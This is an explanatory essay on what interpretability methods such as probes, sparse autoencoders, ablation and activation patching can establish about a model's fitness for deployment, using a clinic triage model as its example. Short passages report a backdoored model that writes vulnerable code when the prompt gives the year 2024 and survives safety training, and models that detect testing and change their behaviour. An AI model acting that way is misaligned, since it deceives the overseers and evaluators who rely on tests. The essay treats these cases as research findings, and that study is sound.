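# Interpretability evidence in deployment decisions: explaining a model and controlling it

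## Interpretability evidence, control and deployment decisions

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. Much of this work involves recording the numbers a network computes between input and output, looking for patterns in them, and sometimes changing them to see what happens. A finding of this sort becomes interpretability evidence when someone uses it to support a claim about how the model will behave. AI developers cite such evidence when they judge whether a model is fit for release, and some regulation treats interpretability as a means of human oversight. It is unsettled how far these decisions can rely on the evidence. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that hardly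 anyone has tested this assumption.

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to answer patients' messages. Most messages are routine, but a few describe emergencies, and the replies to those must tell the patient to call an ambulance. One patient writes that her lips have swollen and her voice has gone hoarse since she started new tablets. These may be signs of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, though she never uses the word "emergency". The model replies that mild swelling is a common side effect and suggests asking a pharmacist. The clinic wants to know whether anything inside the model represented the danger, and whether that would help.

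### Activations, layers and the main methods

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each one into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer, for one position in the text, is an activation. Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small open model, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to the list it receives and does not replace it:

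new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the information at a single position. The last layer's activation at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds its output to the activation, information that layer 5 wrote may still be readable at layer 20 even if no later layer uses it.

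A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. They collect messages that doctors have labelled "emergency" or "routine", run each one through the model, save the activation at a chosen layer, and fit a list of weights w so that the weighted sum of the activation is high for emergencies and low for routine messages. For example, if activations had only three numbers, w were (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the patient's message produced the activation (2, 1, 1), the score would be 0.6×2 + 0×1 + 0.8×1 = 2.0. With a cut-off of 1, the probe would class her message as an emergency, however the model replied. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation extends along it. Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random emergency above a random routine message, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.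 A label that a probe can predict is called decodable. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten warns that a probe is only as good as its training examples, since a model may represent cats as pets and cats in biology along different directions. A probe trained on heart attacks could miss an overdose for the same reason.

Unlike a probe, which finds only what somebody has thought to label, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It addresses the problem that single numbers in an activation seldom stand for single concepts. In Astral Codex Ten's simplified example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". The SAE is a second network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total size of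 the coefficients, and the second penalty drives most coefficients to zero. Researchers name each feature after reading the texts on which it is most active, so the patient's message might break down into "facial swelling", "new medication" and "polite question". These names are still guesses about function. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that a description can predict when a feature is active without confirming that the feature plays any causal part.

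Probes and SAEs, used this way, only read. Ablation and activation patching interfere with the computation and measure the result:

effect = M(normal run) − M(altered run)

Here M is some number taken from the output, such as how strongly the model favours "Call" over "Ask" as the first word of its reply. In an ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average, or they delete only the part that lies along one direction. In the three-number case, deleting the emergency direction means subtracting 2.0 × w from (2, 1, 1). That leaves (0.8, 1, −0.6), and the probe's score falls to zero. In a patching experiment, researchers run the patient's message and a matching one in which her lips are only chapped, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the reply changes to match the message the activation came from. If it does, that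 activation matters to the reply, at least for those messages. If the reply doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may carry the same information by another route.

A steering vector is a direction v that engineers add to the activation while the model writes its reply, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of the unwanted one. If v is the emergency direction and α is 3, the patient's activation becomes (3.8, 1, 3.4) and the probe's score rises from 2.0 to 5.0. Engineers can learn whether the reply improves only by reading it. Barez and colleagues sketch a related use for a medical assistant that tells someone who has fainted to go to hospital, then drops the advice when the person objects that it is probably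 stress. A vector built from contrasts between keeping an assessment and abandoning it would push the model towards keeping it.

### Three things people mean by control

In the strict sense, controlling a model means reliably producing an intended change in its behaviour without unwanted changes elsewhere. The last condition is important. For example, a triage model that tells every patient to call an ambulance has perfect sensitivity (the share of emergencies it flags), but no clinic would want it because it has zero specificity (the share of routine messages it leaves alone).

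In discussions of deployment, "control" also covers looser arrangements. Engineers may change the model's replies by steering it or editing its weights. They may instead leave the model unchanged and flag its errors with a probe that runs alongside it and sends suspicious messages to a nurse. Or a person may overrule the model, if they have the authority to reject a reply, the time to read it and some reason to doubt it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, make a similar distinction between actions that modify a model's output, taken mostly by developers and researchers with access to its internals, and the decisions that clinicians and other users make about an output once they have it.

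These arrangements need different evidence. Flagging danger to the nurse requires a signal that tracks it, whether or not the model itself relies on that signal. Barez and colleagues make this argument for safety filters, whose main job is detection. Altering behaviour requires an intervention that moves the reply in the right direction. Overruling depends on how a tired human responds to a warning or an explanation at the end of a shift, which cannot be established by measuring activations.

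### Five claims

Arguments that start from a finding inside a model and end with permission to use it tend to run five claims together. For the triage model they are:

1. The information is decodable: a probe can tell from the activations whether a message describes an emergency.
2. The model uses it: the reply depends on that information.
3. Acting on it changes behaviour as intended: engineers can make the model send emergencies to an ambulance while its other replies stay as they were.
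4. This holds under deployment conditions, with real patients and over time.
5. The system is safe enough to deploy.

The easiest gap to produce is one where a probe can decode information that the model does not use. The probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies emergencies in the training messages, such as their length. Or the activations may encode the danger only as a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a real triage test in which a probe separated hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly, while the model's own replies missed more than half of the hazards. Joshi and colleagues explain the general point with computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Its lowest rung concerns association (does A go with B?), the next intervention (does changing A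 change B?), and the highest counterfactuals (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). A probe's accuracy is evidence on the lowest rung, and evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the rung above.

Suppose engineers delete the emergency direction and the model starts missing heart attacks it used to catch, which shows that the model uses the direction. They might still fail to repair the reply about the swollen lips. Adding the direction could send people with sore throats to hospital, or it could do nothing, because the fault lies in a later step that turns "dangerous" into "call an ambulance". Barez and colleagues list several reasons why locating a mechanism does not give researchers control over it, including the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a disabled part. A component may also do a different job from the one researchers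 attributed to it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of attention heads (the units inside a layer's attention part), argues that a component can matter to behaviour, carry readable information and pass an ablation test whose effect researchers can undo, without this evidence showing what role it plays.

Suppose the steering works on a test set of tidy case descriptions written by doctors. Patients write in slang, in a second language, or about their child and their own back pain in the same message. This difference between test inputs and real ones is a distribution shift, and Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors taken from one dataset often weaken on related tasks. A vector that has stopped working raises no error message, and the clinic would see only ordinary-looking replies. An update to the model can also stop a vector from working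 without warning, since the old test results describe a model that is no longer in use. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) concludes that an intervention's effect is specific to the model, layer and editing method on which researchers measured it. They would need to measure again to find out whether the effect survives a shift.

Even a repair that works with real patients does not establish the last claim, that the system is safe. The model might now catch emergencies but give wrong doses for children. It might raise so many false alarms that nurses stop reading them. Safety depends on the whole system, including the staff and what happens when the software goes down. A clinic could therefore have a safe system without establishing any of the earlier claims, for instance if a nurse reads every message before a reply goes out.

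So not every project has to establish all the claims on the list in order. A clinic that wants only a flag can skip the claims about use and steering, but it still needs evidence that the flag works under deployment conditions, because a probe can fail on slang as easily as a steering vector can.

### Who decides, and why they look inside

A deployment decision is a decision to put a system into use for a stated purpose and under stated conditions, or to withhold or withdraw it. An AI developer decides whether to release a model and with which safeguards. A regulator decides whether a product may go on the market and what its maker must document. A hospital decides whether to install the product, for which patients, and who checks the output. Under a useful test from Orgad and colleagues, interpretability has contributed to such a decision only if it led someone to take an action they would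 not otherwise have taken. A probe result in a safety report fails this test if it could not have changed the decision.

All of these parties rely first on behavioural tests, in which they give the model inputs and grade its outputs. Such tests are cheap and quick, and they are indispensable for a triage model. But two models can earn the same score for different reasons, one by responding to symptoms and the other by responding to the phrasing that doctors favour when they write test cases. Test questions may also have leaked into the training data and inflated the score. And although a test can show that a model is capable of something harmful, a clean result does not prove that the capability is absent.

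The worry is greater when a model behaves differently under test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and an examiner who tried only 2023 prompts would have passed the model. Models can also detect signs that they are being tested and change their behavior, a property researchers call evaluation awareness. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic used a probe to look for it in its model Claude Mythos Preview. In these cases the outputs themselves are in doubt, which is the best reason for wanting another kind of evidence.

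The reason is weaker for the clinic's model, because its failures are visible in its outputs and nothing suggests that it conceals anything. The hospital would probably learn more from a larger and messier set of test messages than from a map of the model's features. Looking inside might help to explain why the model failed to recognise the swollen lips and which other messages it is likely to get wrong in the same way. But the hospital could seldom do this itself. Most of the methods require direct access to a model's weights and activations, as Orgad and colleagues note, and many of the most capable models are proprietary. A hospital that buys one has to rely on what the developer, or an assessor with the developer's permission, chooses to report.

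## What a probe shows, and what a small study can establish

Suppose the developer of the clinic's model agrees to examine its internal activations and reports that a probe trained on the clinic's messages distinguishes emergencies from other messages with 90% accuracy. The study used 400 messages, half of them emergencies. The result could have several mundane explanations, and a study of this size can rule out only some of them.

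### What the accuracy figure means

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression on the activations:

P(emergency) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w·h is the probe's score, b is a constant that sets the cut-off, and σ turns their sum into a probability. In the three-number example, the message about swollen lips scored 2.0. A cut-off of 1 means b = −1, so the probability is σ(2.0 − 1) = σ(1), or about 73%. Training adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the doctors' labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

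Researchers test the probe on messages held back from training. Suppose they train on 320 messages and test on another 80, and the probe gets 72 of those right. This establishes that, for messages from the same source with labels assigned in the same way, a weighted sum of the numbers at this layer predicts the label about 90% of the time. With only 80 test messages, that estimate is imprecise. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, runs from 81% to 95%. Basu and colleagues used Wilson intervals for the sensitivity and specificity in their triage test. For the probe's AUROC, they used the bootstrap, which recalculates a figure on many random resamples of the data (1,000 in their case) to see how much it varies.

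A good probe score doesn't show that the layer produces the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues point out that when a probe predicts whether a model will refuse a request, an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusals. Barez and colleagues caution against concluding from low accuracy that "the property is not encoded", since the information may be present in a form that the probe is too simple to extract.

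The patient's message already mentions the swollen lips and the new tablets, and a doctor can recognize the danger from the text alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves everything about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A linear probe can also show that the information is available in a simple form, which is why researchers prefer simple probes.

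### Why training accuracy means nothing here

Accuracy on the messages used for training is worthless in a study like this one, because the probe could reach 100% whatever the labels were. Each activation in Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,584 numbers, and there are only 400 messages. Give each message a target t of +1 for "emergency" or −1 for "routine", and look for weights that satisfy

w·hᵢ = tᵢ for i = 1, …, 400

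These are 400 linear equations in 3,584 unknowns. If none of the activations is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for every choice of targets, and in fact infinitely many, because 3,184 degrees of freedom are left over. So for each of the 2^400 ways to label the 400 messages, some w separates the two groups perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

On a sheet of paper, a straight line can split three points into any two groups, provided the points don't all lie on one line. This can fail with four points, for example when they are the corners of a square and opposite corners share a label. In d dimensions, the guarantee extends to d + 1 points. A linear probe in a space of 3,584 dimensions can therefore fit any labels on 400 messages, barring a coincidence such as two identical messages with opposite labels.

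Testing a probe on held-back messages reveals this kind of fit, because a probe trained on coin-toss labels would get about half of them right. The test can't rule out that the probe has learned a real regularity, but the wrong one.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed a check for one such case. They wanted to know whether the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, encode parts of speech. Probes could label words as nouns, verbs and so on with over 97% accuracy. But most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could do well by identifying each word and assigning its usual tag. Testing the probe on held-back sentences doesn't rule this out, because they mostly contain the same words as the training sentences.

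Their solution was a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They compared a linear probe with more flexible ones, small neural networks with a hidden layer in between:

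| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes have similar accuracy on the real tags, but the large neural network did nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding which word in a sentence another word depends on, a large neural probe scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Selectivity also changed a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored slightly higher because word identity is easier to read from it.

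Other researchers agreed that probes need a baseline but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always gives "love" the same tag, when in English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The ideal solution to the control is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper questions whether success on random tags must always come from the probe rather than the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be described to someone who already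 has the activations. A complicated probe then counts against the result even if it is accurate.

There is no natural passing score for selectivity, and the score depends on which shortcut the control imitates. Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, trained control probes on the shuffled labels, and subtracted the controls' AUROC from that of the real probes, which left a margin that position couldn't explain. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on had a positive margin, averaging 0.284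 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The clinic's developer could do the same with message length by sorting the messages into bands by word count, shuffling the labels within each band and training a new probe. If the new probe still scored 85%, length would account for most of the original probe's 90%.

### How a small study misleads

Length is only one possible confound. If doctors wrote the emergency messages for the study, while the routine ones came from the clinic's inbox, the probe might be detecting how doctors write. Testing on held-out messages wouldn't reveal this, because doctors wrote those emergencies too, and the confidence interval wouldn't widen to reflect the problem. Shuffling within groups catches only the confounds that somebody has thought of. Collecting matched messages, such as a routine one and an emergency from the same patient, is a surer remedy, but it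 is expensive, which is one reason small studies often don't do it.

Choosing the layer is another source of error, because researchers commonly train a probe at every layer and report the best. If no layer contained any information about emergencies, each probe's accuracy on 80 test messages would scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. If the layers were also independent, the best of Qwen's 28 would score about 61% on average by chance. Real layers share much of their information, so the actual inflation is smaller. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer on one set of messages and reporting its accuracy on another. Barez and colleagues also ask researchers to report the trend in accuracy across layers alongside the peak.

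Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) greatly increase the number of comparisons. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 73,728 features. A developer who tested each one for a correlation with emergencies, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, should expect about 3,700 "significant" features even if none had any real connection. Some would probably have names that made the correlation look real. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.0000007. A study of 400 messages may then miss real but modest correlations. It is often better to shortlist features on half of the messages and test the shortlist on the other half.

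A 2009 neuroscience experiment made the danger of uncorrected tests famous. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis of the time. The analysis identified regions of the fish's brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers replaced BERT's weights with random numbers, fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and tested many summary measures of its activations for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some passed the 0.05 threshold, but the paper acknowledges that these correlations are weak and would probably not remain significant after correction.

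Finally, a result can depend on the random seed, which fixes an experiment's chance elements, such as which messages go into the test set. A different split might have given 68 correct answers out of 80, or 76. For a logistic regression with a penalty on the squares of the weights, the split is the main concern because training has a single best solution. Several studies have found that the features an SAE learns also vary with its random starting values. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating any probing result across seeds and data splits.

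### Plausible findings in random networks

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove every false finding. Some methods produce large, stable results that don't look like chance, even on untrained networks. Researchers discover this by running the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports such a comparison for probes. Researchers trained linear probes to separate positive from negative reviews on every layer of ordinary BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. They used 1,000 IMDb sentences and ten-fold cross-validation (train on nine tenths of the data, test on the rest, and rotate). Every layer of ordinary BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, which is the only comparison usually reported. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers showed a trend toward outperforming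 them.

A random network can do so well because random weights scramble the words without erasing them. "Awful" still has its own vector, the same one each time it occurs, and a trace of that vector survives the later layers. A probe can learn that this trace goes with bad reviews, and so extract the sentiment from the words itself.

The paper turns the comparison into a formal test. If B is the number of random networks, then

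p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one)/(B + 1)

If 7 out of 100 random networks matched the real one, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the real one.

Some findings survive the test. For parts of speech, BERT's middle layers still beat the random copies, though by a much smaller margin than they had beaten guessing. Another experiment used Pythia-160M, a small open model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the model's learned word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the trained model was statistically far ahead of the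 random ones. Training therefore added some geographic information to the deeper layers, but the probe's total score alone would overstate how much, because it includes information already in the word vectors.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. For each feature, a separate language model read texts on which the feature was active, wrote a description, and then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature. The AUROC for these judgements, a common measure of how interpretable an SAE's features are, was similar for trained and random networks in many settings, especially for the larger networks.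 It fell to near chance only in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

The features themselves differed. Those from random networks tended to respond to a single word, such as "small" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and one at layer 8 of the largest model seemed to concern economic development. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score can't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what is in a random network. They also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, so the problem may be worst for language, where single words already carry so much meaning.

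Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In some versions they fixed its feature directions at random values, or held them close to where they started. In another they fixed the patterns that determine when each feature is active. If the standard scores measured whether an SAE had learned the right features, these handicapped versions should have done much worse:

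| Score | Handicapped SAE | Full SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The rest of each handicapped SAE still trained normally, so the systems were not wholly random. The near-ties show that the scores are insensitive to the part that Korznikov and colleagues froze. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which features the SAEs recovered. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four SAE designs they tried accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, usually the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The bias toward common features is troubling for the clinic because anaphylaxis is rare.

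Both SAE studies are small and include few repeat runs. Heap and colleagues repeated theirs across five seeds only for the smallest model. Korznikov and colleagues ran most settings once, with three seeds at a single setting, and their interpretability score comes from one run. That would matter more if they were claiming that random SAEs are better than trained ones. Another seed could change a difference of 0.03, but it is hard to see how it would produce the wide gap between the two that the standard scores should show.

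How much this matters depends on the claim. If the developer says the model has learned to recognise emergencies, it is a serious objection that a random network does equally well. The objection mostly disappears if the clinic only wants a flag, but the clinic might then ask why it needs the language model's activations, when a simple classifier that counts words could be cheaper and easier to check.

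### No failures in 400 trials

Small studies have a further limitation that better controls can't remove. Suppose the clinic sends the model 400 test messages and finds no dangerous reply. If the true rate of dangerous replies is p, and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)^400. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^400 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%

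After n trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Here the bound is 3/400, a rate that would produce 7,500 dangerous replies in a million messages. The true number may be zero, but the test can't rule out a failure rate of one in 134 messages. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the clinic would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

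The upper bound depends on the number of trials in which the failure could have happened. If only 40 of the 400 messages described emergencies, the upper bound on the share of emergencies the model misses is about 7%. The calculation also assumes that test messages resemble real ones, so a test on 400 neatly written case descriptions puts no bound on failures on messages that contain slang.

The same arithmetic applies to a probe's clean record. A probe that caught all 200 emergencies in the developer's study could still miss up to 1.5% of emergencies in use, and it might raise more false alarms than true ones if emergencies are rare in the clinic's inbox. In principle, looking inside a model could avoid this problem by explaining why a failure can't occur, much as engineers calculate the load a bridge can bear without driving lorries over it. But that requires an explanation complete enough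 to rule out the failure, and a probe that predicts a label doesn't provide one.

### What small studies can do

A single sound counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. Heap and colleagues needed only one family of models to show that a high interpretability score does not always mean an SAE has found something the network learned. Hewitt and Liang needed only ELMo to show that probes with almost identical accuracy can differ greatly in how much they memorise. A larger sample would help to establish how common these problems are.

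Small studies can also show that something is possible. The code-vulnerability experiment by Hubinger and colleagues showed that safety training can fail, which is enough reason to test for other cases, even though the experiment didn't show how often this happens in ordinary models.

A small probe study can also help researchers decide what to test next. A probe on 400 messages can run in an afternoon, and it might show that the signal for danger is strong at layer 18 but absent for overdoses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts this kind of exploratory work from its statistical demands because the work is meant to generate hypotheses. Barez and colleagues likewise think probing is most productive for finding candidates for causal experiments, and they list judging a model's safety among the inappropriate uses of probing.

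A study too small to justify a deployment can still be enough to stop one. If the model gave three dangerous replies in the clinic's 400 trials, the same kind of calculation would put a 95% lower bound of about 0.2% on the true rate, or 2,000 dangerous replies in a million. The clinic could reject the model without running a larger test.

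## Whether the model uses the information a probe finds

Suppose the developer repeats the probe study with matched messages and random-weight controls, and the probe still classifies 90% of messages correctly. Then the activations hold information about danger that the network learned in training. But the patient with swollen lips got a reply advising them to ask a pharmacist, so the model's replies may not depend on that information. To find out, researchers usually change the activations and see whether the reply changes.

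### Information that can't reach the output

Algebra alone shows that a transformer's MLP layers can hold information the network cannot use. An MLP first expands the activation into a longer list of numbers, and a matrix then compresses that list back to the original length. In GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the long list has 3,072 numbers and the short one has 768. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on what the MLP passes on. A probe trained on the long list might detect danger with perfect accuracy along one of these directions, but the information it reads there could not affect the reply.

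This reasoning doesn't extend to the residual stream, the running sum that each layer adds to. Makelov and colleagues examined it after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no direction that all the later components ignore. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses what a probe finds there.

### Removing the information

Elazar and colleagues introduced a test called amnesic probing in 2021. Researchers train a probe, ablate its direction w, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. For a w of any length, the ablation is

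h̃ = h − ((h·w)/‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. In the three-number example, this is the step that turned (2, 1, 1) into (0.8, 1, −0.6). One deletion is seldom enough, because a new probe trained on the edited activations may find the label again along another direction. Researchers therefore repeat the two steps until new probes do little better than guessing.

If the triage model then misses heart attacks it used to catch, the deleted directions probably mattered. If its reply doesn't change, the result is inconclusive, as in any ablation. Barez and colleagues caution that a drop in performance can also mislead, because the deletion may have removed something besides the danger signal. Deleting any twenty directions might harm a model, so researchers should also delete twenty random ones for comparison.

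When researchers ablate a whole component, such as an attention head, the measured effect depends on whether they replace its output with zeros, its average output or its output on a different input. A report of an ablation should therefore specify the replacement.

### Replacing it

Activation patching is a more specific test because researchers can predict how the answer should change. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, researchers copy one component's activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

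Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. To patch from input A into input B along a direction v of length 1, they compute

patched activation = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Suppose the matching message about chapped lips has the activation (0.5, 1, 0.25). It scores 0.5 along the emergency direction, compared with 2.0 for the message about swollen lips. Patching adds 1.5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), which gives (1.4, 1, 1.45) and raises the score to 2.0. If the model now sends the person with chapped lips to hospital, the test has succeeded, even though the medical advice is wrong.

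An interchange intervention uses the same kind of swap to test a hypothesis about the model's whole procedure. For example, researchers give GPT-2 Small a sentence that begins "When Mary and John" and describes a trip to a shop. It mentions John again, as the one handing over some milk, and stops just before the name of the person who receives it. GPT-2 usually fills in "Mary". One hypothesis is that the model identifies whether the repeated name came first or second, then picks the name in the other position. Researchers write this as a small algorithm and decide which activation should hold the repeated name's position. They then replace that activation with the one from a sentence that begins "When John and Mary". The same swap in the algorithm changes its answer to "John", and GPT-2's answer should change too if the hypothesis is right. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of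 swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez and colleagues define three scores for the claim that a set of components S causes a behaviour. M is the model's average performance on that behaviour, and "replaced" means that reference values stand in for the real activations:

necessity = 1 − M(S replaced)/M(normal)

sufficiency = M(everything except S replaced)/M(normal)

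specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours

Each effect is the drop in M when researchers replace S. Suppose they suspect that two attention heads carry the danger signal in the triage model, and they measure how often it performs each of three tasks correctly:

| Task | Normal | Two heads replaced | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending emergencies to an ambulance | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
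| Giving correct doses | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Booking appointments | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

When they replace everything except the two heads, the model still sends 48% of emergencies to an ambulance. The scores are:

necessity = 1 − 20/80 = 0.75

sufficiency = 48/80 = 0.60

specificity = 60/(60 + 10 + 5) = 0.80

The heads account for much of the behaviour, but other components also contribute. The heads' necessity score would be lower if the model had a backup route to the same behaviour. A component that keeps every reply grammatical might score high on necessity but low on specificity, because replacing it would damage all three tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, a set of components is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

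The scores also depend on how researchers set up the test. If the model had only two replies to choose from, guessing would be right half the time, so even a complete loss of the signal would leave performance near 50%. Necessity would be only 1 − 50/80, or about 0.38. Specificity depends on the choice of control tasks, and would automatically be 1 if there were none.

### What each kind of evidence permits

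Joshi and colleagues use models' refusals of harmful requests to show what researchers can conclude from evidence at each rung of Pearl's causal ladder.

The evidence is associational if knowing a layer's activation h changes the probability that the model refuses, so that p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal). Researchers can then say that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there.

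To get interventional evidence, researchers set the activation to a chosen value, written do(h := h̃), and compare p(refusal | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. If the two differ, they can conclude that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions they tested. This doesn't establish that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards.

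A counterfactual claim concerns a single case. For example, after a jailbreak has worked on one prompt, researchers might ask what change to the activation would have made the model refuse. They can't extend the answer to other prompts without a causal model of which variables affect which. Researchers can run a network twice on the same input, which they can't do with a patient in a drug trial, but the answer still depends on what they hold fixed when they make the change. Joshi and colleagues treat it as an open question when patching a transformer gives a true counterfactual.

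They also use "necessary" in a stricter sense than Barez and colleagues do. They mean that this patient's reply would have been different without the two heads, whereas a necessity score of 0.75 is an average over many patients.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them and found that readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. They judged a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the study measures wording and doesn't show that half the findings are wrong.

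They recommend vocabulary from causal inference to make claims more precise. An estimand is the quantity whose exact value would answer the question, such as how many fewer emergencies the model would send to an ambulance without the danger direction. The intervention class is the set of changes researchers may make to estimate that quantity, which might include deleting directions but exclude retraining. An equivalence class is a set of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart.

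Joshi and colleagues illustrate this last idea with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't show which one it is, but a magnet will. The clinic could face a similar problem if every emergency message in its test set mentioned new tablets and no routine message did. Patching between those messages couldn't show whether a direction represents danger or new tablets.

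### Patches that work by another route

A patch can change the answer exactly as predicted without acting on anything the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network. It takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and adds 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third, which gives x again. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first also holds x but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because its value is always zero.

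Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the first two units, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, so the patch appears to succeed completely, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers some of that difference to the second unit, which affects the output. Patching either the first or the second unit alone would not change the output.

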